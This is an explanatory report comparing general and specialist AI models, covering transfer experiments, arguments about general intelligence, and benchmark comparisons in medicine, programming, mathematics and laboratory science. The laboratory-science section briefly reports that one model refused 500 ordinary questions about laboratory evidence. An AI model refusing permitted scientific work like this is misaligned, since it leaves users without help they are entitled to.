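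This is a strong reply to using the No Free Lunch theorem against general learning methods, but it doesn't show that one trained model should do everything. The theorem, like Sutton's Bitter Lesson, is about learning methods, so it can't settle whether to train one system or many.

### Spreading a budget over many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that uses finite energy on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads it over infinitely many, because each task's share would approach zero. This is a fair objection to definitions of intelligence that cover every computable task. But developers of general models need to cover only a finite number of useful tasks, and the argument leaves out transfer between tasks.

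Suppose a developer has 100 units of training to divide among 100 tasks, and that training on one task is worth a tenth as much to each of the others. If the developer trains 100 separate systems, each task gets one unit. If the developer trains one general system on everything, each task gets its own unit plus a tenth of the other 99, or 10.9 units in all. But a developer who cares about only one of the tasks can train a specialist on it alone, and that task then gets 100 units instead of 10.9.

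With no transfer, the general system and the 100 small specialists would perform equally well, and with negative transfer the specialists would do better. The example also assumes that every task has enough data to make use of all the units the developer allocates to it. A specialist with only one firm's ledgers to learn from might learn all it can from them after two units, and the other 98 would be of little use. So the advantage of concentration depends on how many tasks the developer needs, how much training on one task helps with the others, and how much data each task has.

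Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but warn that it can also do harm. Two tasks may need the same limited set of parameters, or training on one may raise a parameter that training on the other lowers. How often this happens is an empirical question. Goldfeder and colleagues see models that route each query to a specialised subset of their parameters as an admission of the problem. But developers train the subsets and the routing together, as parts of one broadly trained model, so a firm that uses such a model is still following the general-first path.

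### Planning and proteins

Another argument for specialisation is that much of what people mean by "doing anything" is planning under uncertainty, and planning is very hard in the worst case. In STRIPS, a standard formal language for planning problems, the planner has facts that may be true or false and actions that change them. Thirty facts allow more than a billion combinations, and each extra fact doubles the number. No known method solves all such problems quickly. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that there is no reason to expect broad generality to take little computation, and that a specialist can avoid the worst cases by restricting the situations, goals and actions it considers.

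Planning is often possible in practice, despite worst-case results showing how hard it can be. A general model can also restrict what it considers once it knows the task. When it schedules a month of audits, it can ignore chess moves and protein shapes. If many clients and clashing deadlines make the audits hard to schedule, a specialist faces the same difficulty. The specialist may still have an advantage if its designers have built in useful shortcuts, but we can't infer the size of that advantage from the worst-case results.

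AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, is a strong example of a specialised system. DeepMind designed both the network and its training for this one problem. In 2021 AlphaFold set a new standard of accuracy, and it has been of enormous value to science.

AlphaFold's success is also the kind we would expect from Ngo's argument. Predicting protein structures has a clear right answer, and biologists had spent decades working out structures that could serve as training data. Running a company has neither advantage. In 2021 no general model could seriously compete at the task, so AlphaFold's victory over earlier specialised methods did not test separate training against adapting a general model.

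Goldfeder and colleagues predict that an AI that both folds laundry and predicts how proteins fold won't match a specialist at the protein task, "unless it internally recovers specialization". This exception makes the prediction hard to test, because if a general system did match the specialist, a defender could always say that part of it must have specialised in proteins. A firm deciding what to build or buy has much more reason to care whether one system can do both jobs well than how that system divides the work internally.

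The paper also argues that customers will neglect models that are too costly, too unreliable or not accurate enough in the areas that matter to them. This is surely right, but an excellent specialised model could also fail in the market if it had too few customers to cover the cost of training it.

### General and universal intelligence

LeCun had put the underlying claim more bluntly in December 2025, when he told a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example was chess, which humans play badly compared with machines because we lack the memory to search through many lines of play.

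Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, as the No Free Lunch theorem implies. But he called the human brain "extremely general", because in theory its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. In this respect, he said, brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He also found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all.

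Goldfeder and colleagues answered in their paper two months later. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean being able to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They say humans can do neither. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They think we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots.

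People can indeed learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks, but this argument, like the one from No Free Lunch, counts tasks that nobody needs done. Suppose an accountant sorts invoices into two piles according to the answers to thirty yes-or-no questions. The number of possible sorting rules has more than 300 million digits. Nearly all of those rules sort invoices arbitrarily and would be useless to any business, so people lose little by being unable to learn them.

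Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't settle much either, because a system that could compute anything in principle may still be slow to learn a useful job. An ordinary laptop with enough added memory is also general in this sense, but it can't learn accounting unless someone gives it a program that learns.

Part of the dispute is about words. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. He also included physical intelligence. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes his remarks at length. His target is extremely broad, but far short of every computable task. Goldfeder and colleagues criticised his definition the following month for leaving out physical skills such as locomotion, but they were quoting an older version that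 mentioned only cognitive tasks. They would still object to calling a target "general" if it is defined by human abilities.

The two men disagreed less about the limits of existing models. Fortune (2026) reported from the same meeting that both doubted large language models were a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis considered the AI systems of the time "nowhere near" it.

### Measuring the speed of adaptation

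Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. They would measure this intelligence by how fast the system acquires new skills. They argue that a checklist of skills would never be complete because the number of possible skills is effectively unlimited. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports that LeCun made a similar point in May 2026, saying that intelligence shows itself when someone solves a new problem without prior training, rather than in accumulated knowledge.

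Speed of adaptation is a sensible measure, but the proposal leaves some difficult choices open. One system might learn to code invoices from ten examples and a week of computing, while another needs ten thousand examples but only an hour. Which ranks higher depends on whether examples or computing time is scarcer. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful, and any test would have to include some tasks and leave out others, which could easily turn it back into a checklist.

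Comparisons of how quickly the two approaches produce a working system also depend on whether they include pretraining time. A pretrained language model can pick up a firm's account codes from a few examples in its instructions, so it looks extremely fast if one ignores the months of training that came before. If those months count, a small model trained only on invoices might be ready first. Counting them makes sense for a developer who needs one system for one stable job. For a developer who expects a steady stream of new jobs, excluding them is more informative, because pretraining happens once and every later job benefits from it.

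On that shorter timescale, general-purpose pretraining has been a great success, and Goldfeder and colleagues do recommend broad training. They write that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires generic knowledge, and that large, reliably labelled datasets often don't exist. They therefore favour self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting some parts from others, as in next-word prediction. They credit this method with the rise of GPT models. They would have a system acquire generic knowledge first and specialise afterwards, which is the general-first path. Their reasoning is close to Ngo's argument from scarce data.

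Some advocates of specialised systems disagree with most developers of language models about what a system should learn to predict. They want "world models", which forecast how a situation will develop, and they would rather have these predict a compact summary of the situation than every word or pixel. They argue that errors in word-by-word prediction build up exponentially. In LeCun's version, if each word has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that an answer of *n* words has no errors is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With a one per cent chance of error per word, the chance of an error-free answer is about 37 per cent for 100 words and less than 0.01 per cent for 1,000. However, the calculation treats every mistake as permanent, and a model that checks its sums can notice a wrong total and correct it.

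Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that any single architecture will be enough. They expect fast adaptation to need a hierarchy of different models, and they worry that the field's focus on language models has narrowed its search for alternatives. Drexler would agree about combining different parts. But a developer who accepts all of this could still begin with broad training, since even a system with many specialised modules needs generic knowledge.

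## Whether skills learned on some tasks carry over to others

The general-first path depends on skills transferring between tasks, and the budget example above assumed a transfer rate of one tenth. In experiments on language models and robots, the amount of transfer varies widely with the tasks, the training method and what the model had already learned.

### How transfer and interference work

Suppose a firm trains one model on two tasks. In one, the model reads lines from bank statements and decides whether money came in or went out. In the other, it does the same for entries in the firm's own cash ledger.

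Both tasks require the model to find the amount, read the date and recognise that "Brit. Telecom" and "BT Group" are the same supplier. A neural network represents this information in patterns of internal activity called features, and both tasks can use the same ones. If one network trains on 500 examples of each task, the parts that read amounts learn from all 1,000.

Varied training data also helps skills carry over. If the amount is always the last number on a line of a bank statement, a model trained only on statements may learn to pick the last number. That rule fails on a ledger whose lines end with a reference number, so training on both favours a rule that works for both layouts. The model is then more likely to cope with a layout it has never seen.

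The tasks conflict over the word "credit", which means money coming into the firm's account on a bank statement but money going out in the firm's cash ledger. Suppose a single parameter *w* stores the word's meaning, with +1 for money in and −1 for money out. Training on statements reduces the penalty (*w* − 1)², and training on the ledger reduces (*w* + 1)². Two separate models can each reduce their penalty to zero, but a shared model has to minimise the sum, 2*w*² + 2. The sum is lowest at *w* = 0, where the two tasks push *w* equally hard in opposite directions and each still has a penalty of 1.

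Adding one parameter removes the conflict. Let *d* be +1 for a statement and −1 for the ledger, and let the model interpret "credit" as *w* + *vd*. With *w* = 0 and *v* = 1 it gets both tasks right, and when training starts from zero, both tasks push *v* in the same direction. Conflicting updates therefore do lasting harm mainly when a network lacks the capacity to distinguish the two situations, or hasn't yet learned to. Large networks have much more capacity than small ones, but a general model also needs to store many more distinctions.

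### Training on mathematics and testing on other work

Mathematics is a convenient subject for transfer experiments because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most models that did well at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other subjects. Gains from reinforcement learning carried over more than those from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers.

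Those models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, excluding any with a wrong answer. The researchers then gave each copy four tests in mathematics, four in other kinds of reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine), and four that need little extended reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions.

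| Average score | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on all twelve tests, although it practised only on mathematical problems. The copy trained by imitation learned nearly as much mathematics but lost more than half its score on the last group of tests. Its score on the instruction-following test fell from 69.2 to 42.3. A firm that fine-tunes a general model on its ledgers runs a similar risk of losing other skills. That loss may not matter if the model only codes invoices, but it would if the same model had to write to clients.

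The averages overstate the gains on other reasoning because they include a planning test on which the original model scored only 10.7 and every trained copy scored above 65. A jump that large after practice at mathematics suggests that the original model had often failed to give its answer in the expected form. On the other three tests, reinforcement learning gained 9.5 points and imitation about one.

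Huan and colleagues also report a "transferability index", which is the percentage gain on other tests divided by the percentage gain on mathematics, times 100. If mathematics improves by 50 per cent of its starting score and programming by 10 per cent, the index is 20. When mathematics has improved, the sign shows whether the other scores rose or fell, but the size can mislead. A third copy, which imitated short solutions, averaged 45.2 on other reasoning, almost the same as the copy that imitated long ones. Its index was 741.5, compared with 68.6 for the long-solution copy, largely because its mathematics score had improved so little.

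The researchers argue that the training methods had different effects because imitation disturbs the network more. They measured how far the model's internal activity moved during training, and it generally moved least under reinforcement learning. But on the tests that need little reasoning, the average shift was 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for imitation of long solutions. A difference that small can hardly explain why the reinforcement learning copy gained 7.5 points on these tests and the imitation copy lost 24.6. The researchers also compared the copies' word choices with the original model's, and reinforcement learning had clearly changed these less.

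### Six kinds of reasoning

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested transfer in more directions. They collected 92,000 problems in six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which mostly means predicting a piece of code's output without running it. They drew 3,000 problems from each domain and used them to train a separate copy of a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with reinforcement learning. They trained another copy on all 18,000 problems, then tested every copy on all six domains. Models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters showed very similar patterns.

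The Qwen models improved substantially on mathematics, programming and science when they practised on other domains, but improved little on logic, simulation and tables unless they practised on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had already seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pretraining. Practice in almost any domain could then draw out that knowledge, while the less familiar domains required the models to learn something new.

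The copy trained on the mixture did about as well in each domain as the copy trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. This is good evidence that six domains can share one model with little interference, but the comparison favours the mixture in two ways. First, the mixed copy had more training, with 15,000 problems on top of the 3,000 that each specialist trained on. Second, the researchers kept the version of each copy with the best average score across all 13 tests, so a copy trained on logic may have done better on logic at another point in its training. Cheng and colleagues also warn that interference may grow as developers add more domains.

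They did find interference when they changed the difficulty of the problems. They trained one copy of the smaller model on mathematics problems of all levels and another mainly on harder ones. The second copy scored 21.7 on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 15.8 for the first. But it scored only 73.1 on HumanEval, a test of fairly easy programming, compared with 82.3 for the first, and its accuracy there collapsed after about 100 training steps. It also did three points worse on one test about tables and 3.5 points better on another. Each test used at most 200 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise.

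A developer should therefore use the harder problems if the model is only meant for competition mathematics, but should be more careful with them if it is meant to be general. The claim that practising mathematics helps programming is also too coarse, because the effect depended on which mathematics problems the model practised.

### Twelve household tasks and a hundred

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AutoLab and Anyverse Dynamics, reports that a model trained on 12 household tasks did better on those 12 than a shared model trained on all 100. The models controlled a simulated robot and learned from 200 human demonstrations of each task, such as cooking hot dogs or tidying a bedroom. The comparison was made during development, and the paper gives no scores for it, so the gap could be large or small.

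In a related comparison, the researchers built a bank of models trained on different subsets of the tasks and assigned one model to each task. Over all 100 tasks, the bank met 60 per cent of the goal conditions on average, against 46 per cent for the shared model, and completed 41 per cent of attempts in full, against 27 per cent. Specialisation accounts for only part of the difference, because the researchers used earlier evaluations to choose a model and settings for each task, but had to use one version of the shared model throughout.

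Interference would explain why the shared model did worse, and the researchers worry that broad training dilutes the representations needed for a particular task. But with equal total training, a model learning 12 tasks also gets about eight times as much training on each task as a model learning 100. The shared model might have caught up with more training or more parameters. The researchers say they have yet to test, with equal numbers of parameters and equal computing power, possible remedies such as giving a shared model several smaller control modules.

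Another experiment in the same work provides evidence for broad training. The researchers trained a model on 12 tasks from different starting points. It met 22 per cent of the goal conditions when it started from a general model of images and text, and 48 per cent when it started from a model that had already learned to control the robot on all 100 tasks. The 100 tasks included the 12, so some of the benefit was extra practice on those 12, and the experiment doesn't show how much came from the other 88.

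Joint training also seems to have produced some useful improvisation. In one run, the robot dropped a boxing glove on its way to the washing machine, bent down, picked it up and finished the wash. The demonstrations of that task included no such recovery, so the researchers think the model reused skills for retrieving and carrying objects, though they can't say which tasks taught it those. The robot made similar recoveries with a bottle and an ear of corn, but ran out of time in both cases.

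Even the 12-task model in that experiment started from a general model of images and text, so it was a general model specialised afterwards. The robotics results are therefore a reason to specialise after broad training, but they don't show how well a robot model trained from scratch on 12 tasks would have done.

### When a general model can match every specialist

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) sets out conditions under which a general model should lose nothing by being general. His theory concerns models that predict the next word. It treats a model as a way of sorting situations into groups, where the model makes the same predictions for every situation in a group. For a given way of sorting, the lowest possible prediction error is

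H(*Y* | *C*, *W*) + I(*Y*; *W* | *C*, *X*),

where *Y* is the next word, *C* is the text so far, *W* is the true situation and *X* is the group the model puts it in. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model knew the situation exactly. The second is the excess error, which comes from treating different situations alike. It is zero only if the model never groups together situations that the training text distinguishes.

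He proves that a general model with no excess error on a whole mixture of tasks will match or outperform a specialist on each of them. If any task in the mixture requires a distinction, the mixture requires it too. A model with no excess error on the mixture therefore has none on any of the tasks, and no specialist can have less than zero. The argument doesn't rely on skills transferring between tasks, only on the general model keeping every distinction that any of the tasks requires.

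A general model with limited capacity may be unable to match specialists on every task. Suppose transactions are either business or personal and either domestic or foreign, with all four combinations equally common. One task is to tell whether a transaction is for business, and another is to tell whether it is domestic. If a small model can sort transactions into only two groups, a specialist in either task can sort by the fact it needs and have no excess error. A general model that sorts by business and personal can only guess whether a transaction is domestic, so its excess error on that question is one bit. When both questions are equally common, its excess error averages half a bit, and no other division into two groups does better. If the general model could sort transactions into four groups, it would match both specialists.

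Dalla Riva proves more generally that if no model of a given type can tell apart all the situations that the training text distinguishes, every model of that type has some excess error. The theorem about specialists then no longer applies, and a specialist that has fewer situations to tell apart may well outperform the general model.

If training favours simple models, a general model is especially likely to neglect rare tasks. Dalla Riva represents this preference as a penalty on each bit of detail that a model keeps. For example, a distinction that divides cases evenly takes one bit to keep and can remove one bit of error whenever it matters. If it matters in one prediction in a thousand, it reduces a general model's error by 0.001 bits on average, so with a penalty of 0.01 per bit the model does better to drop it. A specialist that needs the distinction for every prediction reduces its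 error by a full bit and does better to keep it. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that real training follows this rule exactly, but the example shows how a large general model could neglect an obscure tax rule that a small accounting model handles well.

The theorem also describes the best predictions a model could make with the distinctions it has, and training may not produce them. Dalla Riva checked parts of the theory with very small language models, where he could measure the relevant quantities directly. For commercial models he offers only indirect predictions. Nobody has shown that a leading model is free of excess error on all the tasks people use it for, and that condition becomes harder to meet as the number of tasks grows.

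### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and people sometimes infer from this that skills carry over between tasks. Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores, and Charles Spearman named the common factor *g*. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to these correlations between abilities, rather than to how many abilities someone has.

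The research institute Epoch AI used principal component analysis to look for a common factor in AI benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models, then looks for further combinations uncorrelated with it. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a second of borderline significance when compared with random data. Models that scored high on the second component tended to be good at tasks that require acting as an agent and bad at vision and mathematics, and the institute named it after Anthropic's Claude models.

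A large common component means that one number predicts a model's results on many tests fairly well, but it doesn't show that learning one subject helped with another. Suppose three developers have 10, 20 and 40 units of training, each divides its units equally among ten subjects, and there is no transfer. Their models get 1, 2 and 4 units in every subject. The models then rank in the same order in all ten subjects, and a single factor, the total amount of training, explains all the differences between them.

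Transfer can also be strong when no single ranking of models holds across tasks. Suppose one developer trains a model with 90 units of mathematics and 10 of programming, another does the reverse, and training in each subject counts half as much towards the other. The first model has the equivalent of 95 units in mathematics and 55 in programming, while the second has 55 and 95. Training in each subject has helped the other a great deal, but the model that is better at mathematics is still worse at programming.

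Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that correlations are higher for benchmarks with scores from many years of models, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A model from 2025 would beat one from 2019 at both poetry and tax work even if neither skill affected the other.

Single-number indexes can't show whether skills carry over either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, assumes that every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty can be placed on one scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, uses four scales instead, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one earlier study, from 2023, found three factors underlying model performance (reasoning, comprehension and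 language modelling), while another 2023 study found only one.

The common factor remains useful to forecasters as long as developers keep improving their models in every subject at once, but it would be much less reliable for a job that no developer had trained for. To find out whether skills carry over to such a job, researchers have to change the training in one domain and measure the effect in another, as Huan and Cheng did.

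### Similar and distant tasks

Skills usually carry over better between similar tasks. Dalla Riva trained small language models on English, French and German. The models' predictions were worse on Italian and Finnish, and worse again on the Voynich manuscript, a medieval text in an undeciphered script. Difficulty also matters. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, practice in other domains helped with easier mathematics and programming tests, helped less with hard ones in the same subjects, and barely helped with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which the models began with very low scores.

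Models may often carry over a way of working from one task to another, rather than knowledge of a subject. Huan and colleagues examined which words reinforcement learning had made more or less likely in mathematical answers, and found that many were logical connectives such as "But" and "So". A model that has learned to stop and reconsider can also do so in chemistry or programming, provided it already knows some of the subject.

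Cheng and colleagues report results that fit this reading. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. On competition mathematics, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, so training had mostly made it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. On logic puzzles of a kind that was probably rare in the pretraining data, the trained models solved some that the originals did not, but they had practised that kind of puzzle directly during training.

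Training on a wider range of reasoning tasks also did little to improve instruction following, a skill outside reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six reasoning domains scored 35.8 on a test of this skill, while three models with narrower training scored between 32.7 and 39.6.

The hardest case for the general-first path is a job such as chief executive, Ngo's example, and these experiments don't come close to testing it. They use questions with definite answers that a model can complete in a single session. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) adds that earlier transfer studies, including those by Huan and Cheng, trained models without tools, which an agent doing office work would use constantly.

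The unfamiliar domains in Cheng and colleagues' study are probably the nearest comparison, and they give mixed evidence. Practice on other subjects did little for logic puzzles, which is evidence against a model picking up an unfamiliar job with no practice. But 3,000 puzzles, less than a hundredth of the 360,000 decisions in the chief-executive example, were enough for a pretrained model to improve. The comparison is limited because major business decisions can't be retried or marked immediately, whereas the models made 16 attempts at each puzzle every time it came up in training, and a program marked each attempt immediately.

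## Direct comparisons of general and specialist models

A firm choosing an AI accountant compares finished products, which differ in size, age, training data and price as well as in how broadly their developers trained them. Any of these differences could explain why one product outperforms another. Such comparisons are therefore weaker evidence about causes than controlled experiments on transfer, but they are closer to the choice that buyers face. Nearly all the specialists in recent comparisons are adapted from general models, so even when they outperform general models, the results support training a general model first and specialising it afterwards.

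### Finance and medicine

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model it had trained from scratch. Roughly half the training text was financial, much of it from Bloomberg's own archives, and the rest was general. This made BloombergGPT close to a purpose-built specialist, although Bloomberg evidently thought a finance model also needed a lot of general text. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. When outside researchers later ran GPT-4 on some of the public financial tests Bloomberg had used, it outperformed BloombergGPT on most of them. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training cost, but both were almost certainly much larger than BloombergGPT's, so the result may only show that a bigger model beat a smaller one.

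Many more comparisons come from medicine, and the early ones favoured specialists. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) tested models of only 345 million parameters, pretrained on clinical text and then fine-tuned on labelled data for each task. They substantially outperformed general models that received only instructions and examples, but this means the study was partly comparing fine-tuning with prompting.

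Results from 2024 were mixed. In *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024), GPT-4 beat every other language model tested, general or medical, on every dataset. But at finding disease names in text, it scored 71.3 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed names and false alarms, while the best reported system scored 90.0. *Med42-v2* (2024) reported that a medical version of Meta's open model Llama 3 beat GPT-4 on all of its medical question sets. Prompting also affected how general models performed. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, a set of prompting techniques called Medprompt let a general model match or beat medically fine-tuned ones on standard tests. Medprompt picks relevant worked examples for each question and combines several answers, shuffling the multiple-choice options each time.

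More recent comparisons mostly favour general models. *BRIDGE* (2025) ranked 95 models on text from real clinical practice. The best medical model, Google's MedGemma-27B, came 14th, although it beat several larger general models. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, a blinded study at several centres, ChatGPT-5 Thinking received higher ratings than OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, two products built for clinicians.

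Specialist tools sometimes match or beat general ones. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot came top of 15 tools in *Battle of the Bots*, which used 126 questions about bone and joint infections. In *GastroGPT*, experts rated a model customised for gastroenterology at 8.3 out of 10 and general models at 5.6 to 7.8. However, the researchers had built the customised model themselves and tested it on simulated cases. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites one paper reporting that general models outperform specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks, and another arguing that limited benchmarks restrict what such a comparison can show.

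The fairest way to measure the value of medical training is to compare a medical model with the general model it was built from. *Medmarks* (2026) made this comparison and found that medical training improved results on most of its datasets. However, medical models often perform worse than the best general ones.

Both can be true if general models improve quickly. Suppose medical training adds 5 points to a model's score, and the best general models gain 10 points a year. A medical model built on the newest general model leads it by 5 points. One built on a six-month-old base ties with the newest general model, and one built on a year-old base trails it by 5, even though medical training added 5 points in each case. To keep the lead, the developer has to repeat the training on each new base.

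### Programming contests

The best-documented case of a general model overtaking a specialist comes from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. OpenAI took part in 2024 with o1-ioi, a specialist it made by giving its general model o1 further reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi.

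OpenAI's engineers also designed a procedure for the contest. They had the model write 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, then grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs. A scoring formula ranked the groups, and the system submitted programs from the highest-ranked ones, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem. With this procedure, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, in the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its programs per problem at random would have scored about 156.

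OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general model. It sampled about 1,000 programs per problem and simply submitted the 50 that took the most computation to generate. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. On Codeforces, a programming contest website, o3 reached a rating of 2724, compared with 2214 for o1-ioi. During training, o3 had also developed its own version of the engineers' checks, often writing a slow but simple program and comparing its results with those of its faster one.

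o3 had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi and, for the IOI problems, newer training data, so the comparison was not matched. The paper doesn't break down that training, and o3 may have practised programming more than the specialist did. The result is much better evidence against o1-ioi's hand-designed procedure than against specialist training, because o3 did better without any such procedure, as Sutton's Bitter Lesson would predict.

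OpenAI's later systems have continued to win. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that one of them solved all five algorithmic problems at an elite contest in Japan and scored 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300. The system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program that let it use more computation on each problem. OpenAI says it doesn't train these systems specifically for each competition. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that OpenAI also won the event's other division, for open-ended problems, where a human had narrowly beaten its model a year earlier.

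The strongest result at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) comes from a general model that was specialised afterwards. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) took NVIDIA's general model Nemotron-3-Ultra and fine-tuned it on contest problems with solutions written by GLM-5.2, another general model. During the 2026 contest, their system scored 535.4, while the best human scored 498.27. They believe it is the first AI system to outscore every human contestant on a set of IOI problems. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and used up to 760 graphics processors.

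It is unclear how much the specialised training contributed. On the 2025 problems, the specialist scored 59.4 per cent from a single attempt, below the 66.0 per cent scored by GLM-5.2, its general teacher. Much of the contest score came from a search procedure that generated hundreds of programs per problem, submitted a varied selection, and used the marks to guide the next round. The published 2026 results don't include GLM-5.2 with the same procedure. Some of the same researchers had already used search to bring a general model, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b, to the 2025 gold standard (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*).

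Ficek and colleagues also measured what fine-tuning added to two Nemotron models. On the 2025 IOI problems, it raised the small model's score from 21.7 to 46.7 per cent, but the large model's only from 45.5 to 50.7. This suggests that specialisation adds less to a stronger model, although the small model was also trained more, with three passes through 1.2 million examples against the large model's single pass through fewer than half a million. Both models were trained on solutions from a weaker teacher than GLM-5.2. With GLM-5.2's solutions, the large model gained 13.9 points instead of 5.2.

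Specialisation can also make up for a model's smaller size. After further reinforcement learning, the small specialist, which uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, scored 48.5 per cent on the IOI problems. That was slightly more than the unspecialised large model, which uses 55 billion. The small specialist remained slightly behind on two other programming tests.

### Mathematical olympiads

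DeepMind attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with two dedicated systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and people first had to translate the problems into that language. Together, the systems earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. They solved four of the six problems but took two to three days, according to KultureGeek's *Des IA décrochent un score parfait à un célèbre concours de mathématiques* (2026).

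In 2025 an advanced version of Gemini, DeepMind's general model, earned a gold-medal score of 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' time limit. AlphaProof had worked on different problems, and a year of progress separated the two systems. DeepMind had also given this version of Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning, while AlphaProof had started from a pretrained language model. The comparison is therefore closer to one between two adapted systems than one between a pure specialist and a pure generalist.

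By 2026 the mathematical olympiad was too easy to show whether general or specialist models were better. KultureGeek reports perfect scores for general models from OpenAI and Anthropic and for Axiom Math, a system built for mathematics. Some of these results come from an investor's own tests.

### Laboratory science

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra, gel images and microscope pictures. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent, and the four science models averaged 25.0 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9 per cent.

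The researchers warn that their comparison does not separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size, training or settings. All four science models also belong to one family, Intern, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, because few science models could handle the images. The best of them, Intern-S2, scored 32.8 per cent and beat eight of the general models. Some of the researchers are members of Alibaba's Qwen team, whose models are in the general group. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 questions, and these counted as wrong answers, which biased the comparison in favour of the science models. It got 342 of the other 616 right, or 55.5 per cent, although those 616 may have been easier than the ones it refused.

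The science models' mistakes suggest that specialisation may have a drawback. Han and colleagues sorted errors by their main cause. One cause, giving a familiar scientific explanation instead of reading the evidence in the image, accounted for about 40 per cent of the errors of three of the four science models, compared with a median of 21.5 per cent across all 28 models. The fourth science model was close to the median. Heavy training on scientific facts may make a model more likely to give the textbook answer when the picture shows something else.

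Intern-S1-Pro came last of the 28 models, with 16.3 per cent, but it is far ahead of the leading general models on some other scientific tests. Its developers' report, *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), compares it with Biology-Instruction, a smaller specialist language model, on 21 biological tasks, such as predicting a protein's fluorescence from its sequence. Both models trained on the same underlying data, which the developers had reworded into more fluent text for Intern-S1-Pro. Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 and Biology-Instruction 39.24.

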